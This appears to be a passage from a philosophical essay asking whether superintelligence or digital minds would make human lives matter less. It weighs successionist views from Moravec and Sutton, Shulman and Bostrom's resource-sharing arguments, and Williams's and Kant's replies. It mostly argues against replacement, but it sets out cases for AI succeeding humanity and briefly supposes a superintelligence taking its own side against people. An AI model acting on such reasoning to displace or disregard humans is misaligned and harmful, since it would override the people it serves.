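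Human concerns could get a smaller share of a superintelligence's attention without being neglected. People ignore small troubles partly because they can't attend to everything. For example, a nurse with forty patients has to leave some of them waiting. A superintelligence might have enough attention for all forty, but whether it would help them depends on its goals.

Some people would still feel diminished because humans were no longer the best. The philosopher Iddo Landau calls the underlying belief, that a life must be excellent or exceptional to be worth much, perfectionism. He argues against it in *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World* (2017), partly because people who judge their own lives this way would think it cruel to judge others the same way. The belief also has a strange consequence for the whole species, because if human worth depended on nobody being cleverer, humans could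 already have lost it to an undiscovered civilization in another galaxy.

### Welcoming a successor

Successionists can agree with all this and still think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early and unusually warm advocate of this view. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), he called intelligent machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

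Moravec did not despise human concerns. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he proposed a comfortable retirement for humanity, in which taxes on robot companies would fund a pension for everyone and only humans could vote. In *After Life* (1989), he complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". He hoped people would transfer their minds into computers and take part in the discoveries.

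Moravec's comparison of robots with children is a poor argument that greater minds would make human lives matter less. A bus driver's life doesn't matter less because his daughter becomes a surgeon. The comparison also makes replacement sound gentler than it might be. Children outlive parents who would have died anyway, whereas Moravec allowed that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. *Why I am not a successionist* offers a less flattering comparison, in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but they aren't the chimpanzees' descendants.

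Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found the study of how machines learn from reward, thinks that succession by AI or by technologically enhanced humans is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons:

1. No government or organization can decide for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
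4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

These reasons support the influence claim but don't bear on worth, since beings can gain power even if their lives have no more value than ours. Sutton also encourages people to feel proud, saying that from "the point of view of the universe" the arrival of designed minds is one of four great stages in a history that includes the making of stars and the beginning of life. But a stage isn't necessarily better because it comes later.

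Sutton said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary where possible. That principle gives ordinary people's wishes a weight they don't obviously have in his history of the universe.

*The standard case for delaying AI* makes a better argument, based on what would survive. Most disasters that killed everyone would also end civilization. If AIs replaced humanity, their civilization could continue and perhaps spread between galaxies, so the future might still contain a great deal of value if the AIs' lives were worth living. Some people want such a future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor". When former congressman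 Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organizer told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

The strongest argument for successionism starts from what makes human lives good. If happiness, love and understanding are good in people, they should be good in machines, and machines might have far more of them. But this shows only that a world with such machines could be better than one without them. To justify replacing people, a successionist also has to believe that someone else's gain can make up for the loss of a person. Hardly any parent would exchange a six-year-old for a happier one, even though the exchange would increase total happiness.

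*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such beliefs may spread because AI's dangers are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable is a relief. That may be true, but the belief that humans will always matter most is also comforting, so explaining why a belief appeals to people can't settle whether it is correct.

### Larger claims on what there is

Machines could have a strong claim to human resources even if nobody wanted them to replace humanity. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds that have their own experiences and interests. It uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources.

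They describe nine ways this might happen. The simplest is that digital minds may need less energy than people. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, that would provide 120 months of life instead of one. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so live through thousands of years in one calendar year.

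A greater mind might also be happier than ours. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having young, while no single meal does nearly as much good. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could make a mind whose pleasures were as strong as our worst pains. Even if well-being consists in getting what you want, a mind that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars would already have everything it wanted.

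Strict utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, would then have to give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of fairness can also leave people without enough to live on. Suppose a country of ten million people pays everyone $20,000 a year, which costs $200 billion. If 990 million digital minds with an equal claim join them, the same money provides $200 each. A digital mind might live on that, but a person couldn't. The people would starve even though the government treats them as equal to the digital minds, because the money is split among too many recipients.

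*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of being outweighed. A mind that gets more from a dollar than you do has a stronger claim to it. A crowd of minds exactly like yours also outweighs you, though no individual in it has a stronger claim than you. The objection is sound, and it matters for the value claim because being outnumbered by minds like yours doesn't make your life matter less than any one of theirs.

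Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests because it has a higher moral status. They note that the idea of such a status is controversial. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees, depends on mental abilities, and could go beyond the human level.

If a dog's pain counts for less than an equal human pain because the dog is less intelligent, then by the same reasoning a person's pain would count for less than a superintelligence's equal pain. People can avoid this conclusion by counting equal pains equally, but then they have to give the dog's pain more weight. Otherwise they need a reason for ranking humans above dogs that doesn't also rank superintelligences above humans.

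If morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create happy people, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and may have a duty not to if they would harm us. Few people accept the strict version of this principle, because it also implies that we owe nothing to future generations threatened by climate change. The principle also wouldn't help once super-beneficiaries existed, because they would then be among the people it requires us to make happy.

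Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which digital minds would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times all the wealth in the world today. The hard part would be making the arrangement last, for the same reasons Duvenaud worried about a family living on an acre that digital minds could use.

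### Taking humanity's side

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The British philosopher Bernard Williams had rejected a similar accusation about favouring humans over animals in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". In his summary on the University of Oregon's page of the same name, he says critics who compare loyalty to humanity with racism or sexism are trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

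Sutton's phrase has a long history in ethics. *Science and Speciesism* quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good is no more important than another's. Williams replied that the universe has no point of view. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Williams argued that humans haven't failed a test of cosmic significance, because there is no such test.

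This is a good reply to Sutton, but it doesn't rule out comparing human lives with others. Kahane points out that we can consider everything of value at once without assuming that the universe has opinions. The metre is a human invention, but it can be used to measure distances on the Moon. Similarly, someone can use entirely human standards to ask whether a machine's suffering is worse than a human's. Superintelligences would also have their own points of view, so Williams's claim that there is "no other point of view except ours" would no longer be true.

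Another of Williams's arguments allows for this. He imagined superior beings arriving from space, disgusting to look at but well-meaning and wise, who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left for people to ask would then be whose side they were on. According to the course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, he believed that partiality towards those who share our form of life needs no justification. But he also thought that people should care about other creatures, so this partiality doesn't justify cruelty to them.

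Williams's critics see this as mere partiality. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends him against the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how similar this partiality is to racism, and that species membership is arbitrary. White people who refused to serve black people could also have said they were taking their own side.

Williams distinguished racism from favoring human beings by the reasons people give for each. Racists who have to defend themselves usually claim, falsely, that the other race is stupid or dangerous. People who give "He's a human being" as a reason have never needed a false claim like that to support it. This difference is real, but a racist who admitted that he simply preferred his own race would be no better for being honest.

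Impartiality also has dangers. Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, argues that an impartial spectator who wanted to maximize human welfare might decide to enslave or eliminate people he considered "low grade". A superintelligence that reasoned this way might put all humans in that category. Cottingham also thinks that people who start from partial attachments can find good reasons to respect everyone, because the habits a good person needs depend on one another. If a father is tender with his own children but brutal to the neighbours', his tenderness is probably flawed.

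It is less clear where human loyalty should stop. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) sets Williams against supporters of human enhancement, who see nothing special in belonging to a species. If a woman moved her mind into a computer, as Moravec hoped to, her brother might well still take her side. Shulman and Bostrom add that if loyalty depends on social ties, an AI that has worked beside someone for years may have a better claim to that person's loyalty than a stranger on another continent.

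Anyone can take sides, too. *Alignment and succession* defends people's right to protect themselves even if someone "proved" that another future would be better. A reader replied that the founders of AI companies could also refuse to be persuaded and keep building AI. A superintelligence could also take its own side, and would probably win. Williams's argument lets people resist the conclusion that they should step aside, but it gives a superintelligence no reason to spare them.

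### Worth that never depended on ability

In religious and Kantian ethics, human worth does not depend on intelligence, so a superintelligence would not reduce it. Many Jews and Christians, for example, believe that God made every person in his own image, which gives a newborn and a dying man the same worth as a genius.

Kahane argues that a perfect God would be so much more valuable than humans that we could be genuinely central to the universe only if God doesn't exist. Yet believers have usually felt the reverse. For thousands of years, people who believed in a mind immeasurably greater than their own have prayed to it about harvests and sick children, because they thought it cared. Their example suggests that a greater mind doesn't by itself make human concerns feel pointless, though it offers much less reassurance about a superintelligence that didn't care about us.

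The philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that persons, unlike things, have a dignity, which means they have no equivalent that could replace them. If he was right, the exchange that successionists propose cannot be justified, because no number of happier beings makes up for the loss of a person.

Dignity in Kant's sense depends on one ability, the capacity to reason about what one ought to do, but it doesn't increase with skill at such reasoning. In the same way, an eighteen-year-old and a professor of politics have one vote each, although the professor knows far more about government. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar view, that humans have a full moral status that nothing can exceed. They find it suspicious when a theory puts the best possible size for a mind exactly at the human level. A theory that bases dignity on a threshold doesn't need that coincidence, because the threshold only has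 to lie somewhere below ordinary human reasoning.

Babies and people with severe dementia may fall below the Kantian threshold, the ability to reason morally, so Kantians need a further argument to include them, while the religious view does not. Machines that could reason morally would meet the threshold and be our equals, and it would be wrong to kill a person for their benefit. But equals can still have competing needs, and equal dignity doesn't determine how to divide $200 billion among a billion of them.

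### The difference between mattering less and being outweighed

A woman with a broken wrist is waiting in a hospital when the victims of a bus crash arrive. The doctors rightly treat them first. Her wrist still hurts and matters as much as it did before, which is why somebody comes back for her when the others are safe.

Most of the arguments that human lives would matter less show only that other interests could outweigh human concerns. Digital minds might outnumber people, benefit more from each dollar or even have a higher moral status, and any of these could give their interests priority. But that priority would affect people only where the two sets of interests conflicted, so the result would depend on how much there was to share and who divided it. A rich enough world could meet everyone's needs. If digital minds took everything, people might die without what they needed, and their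 deaths would be as bad as they are now.

Greater minds would make human lives matter less in themselves only if the worth of those lives came from something greater minds could remove. That would have to be humans' status as the cleverest beings, their rarity, or their usefulness to others. Rarity is the most plausible of these, but it accounts for only part of what people value in one another. Anyone who thinks worth depends on being the cleverest has to explain why it didn't already belong to only a few people. If worth depended on usefulness, people would lose it once they were too old to work.
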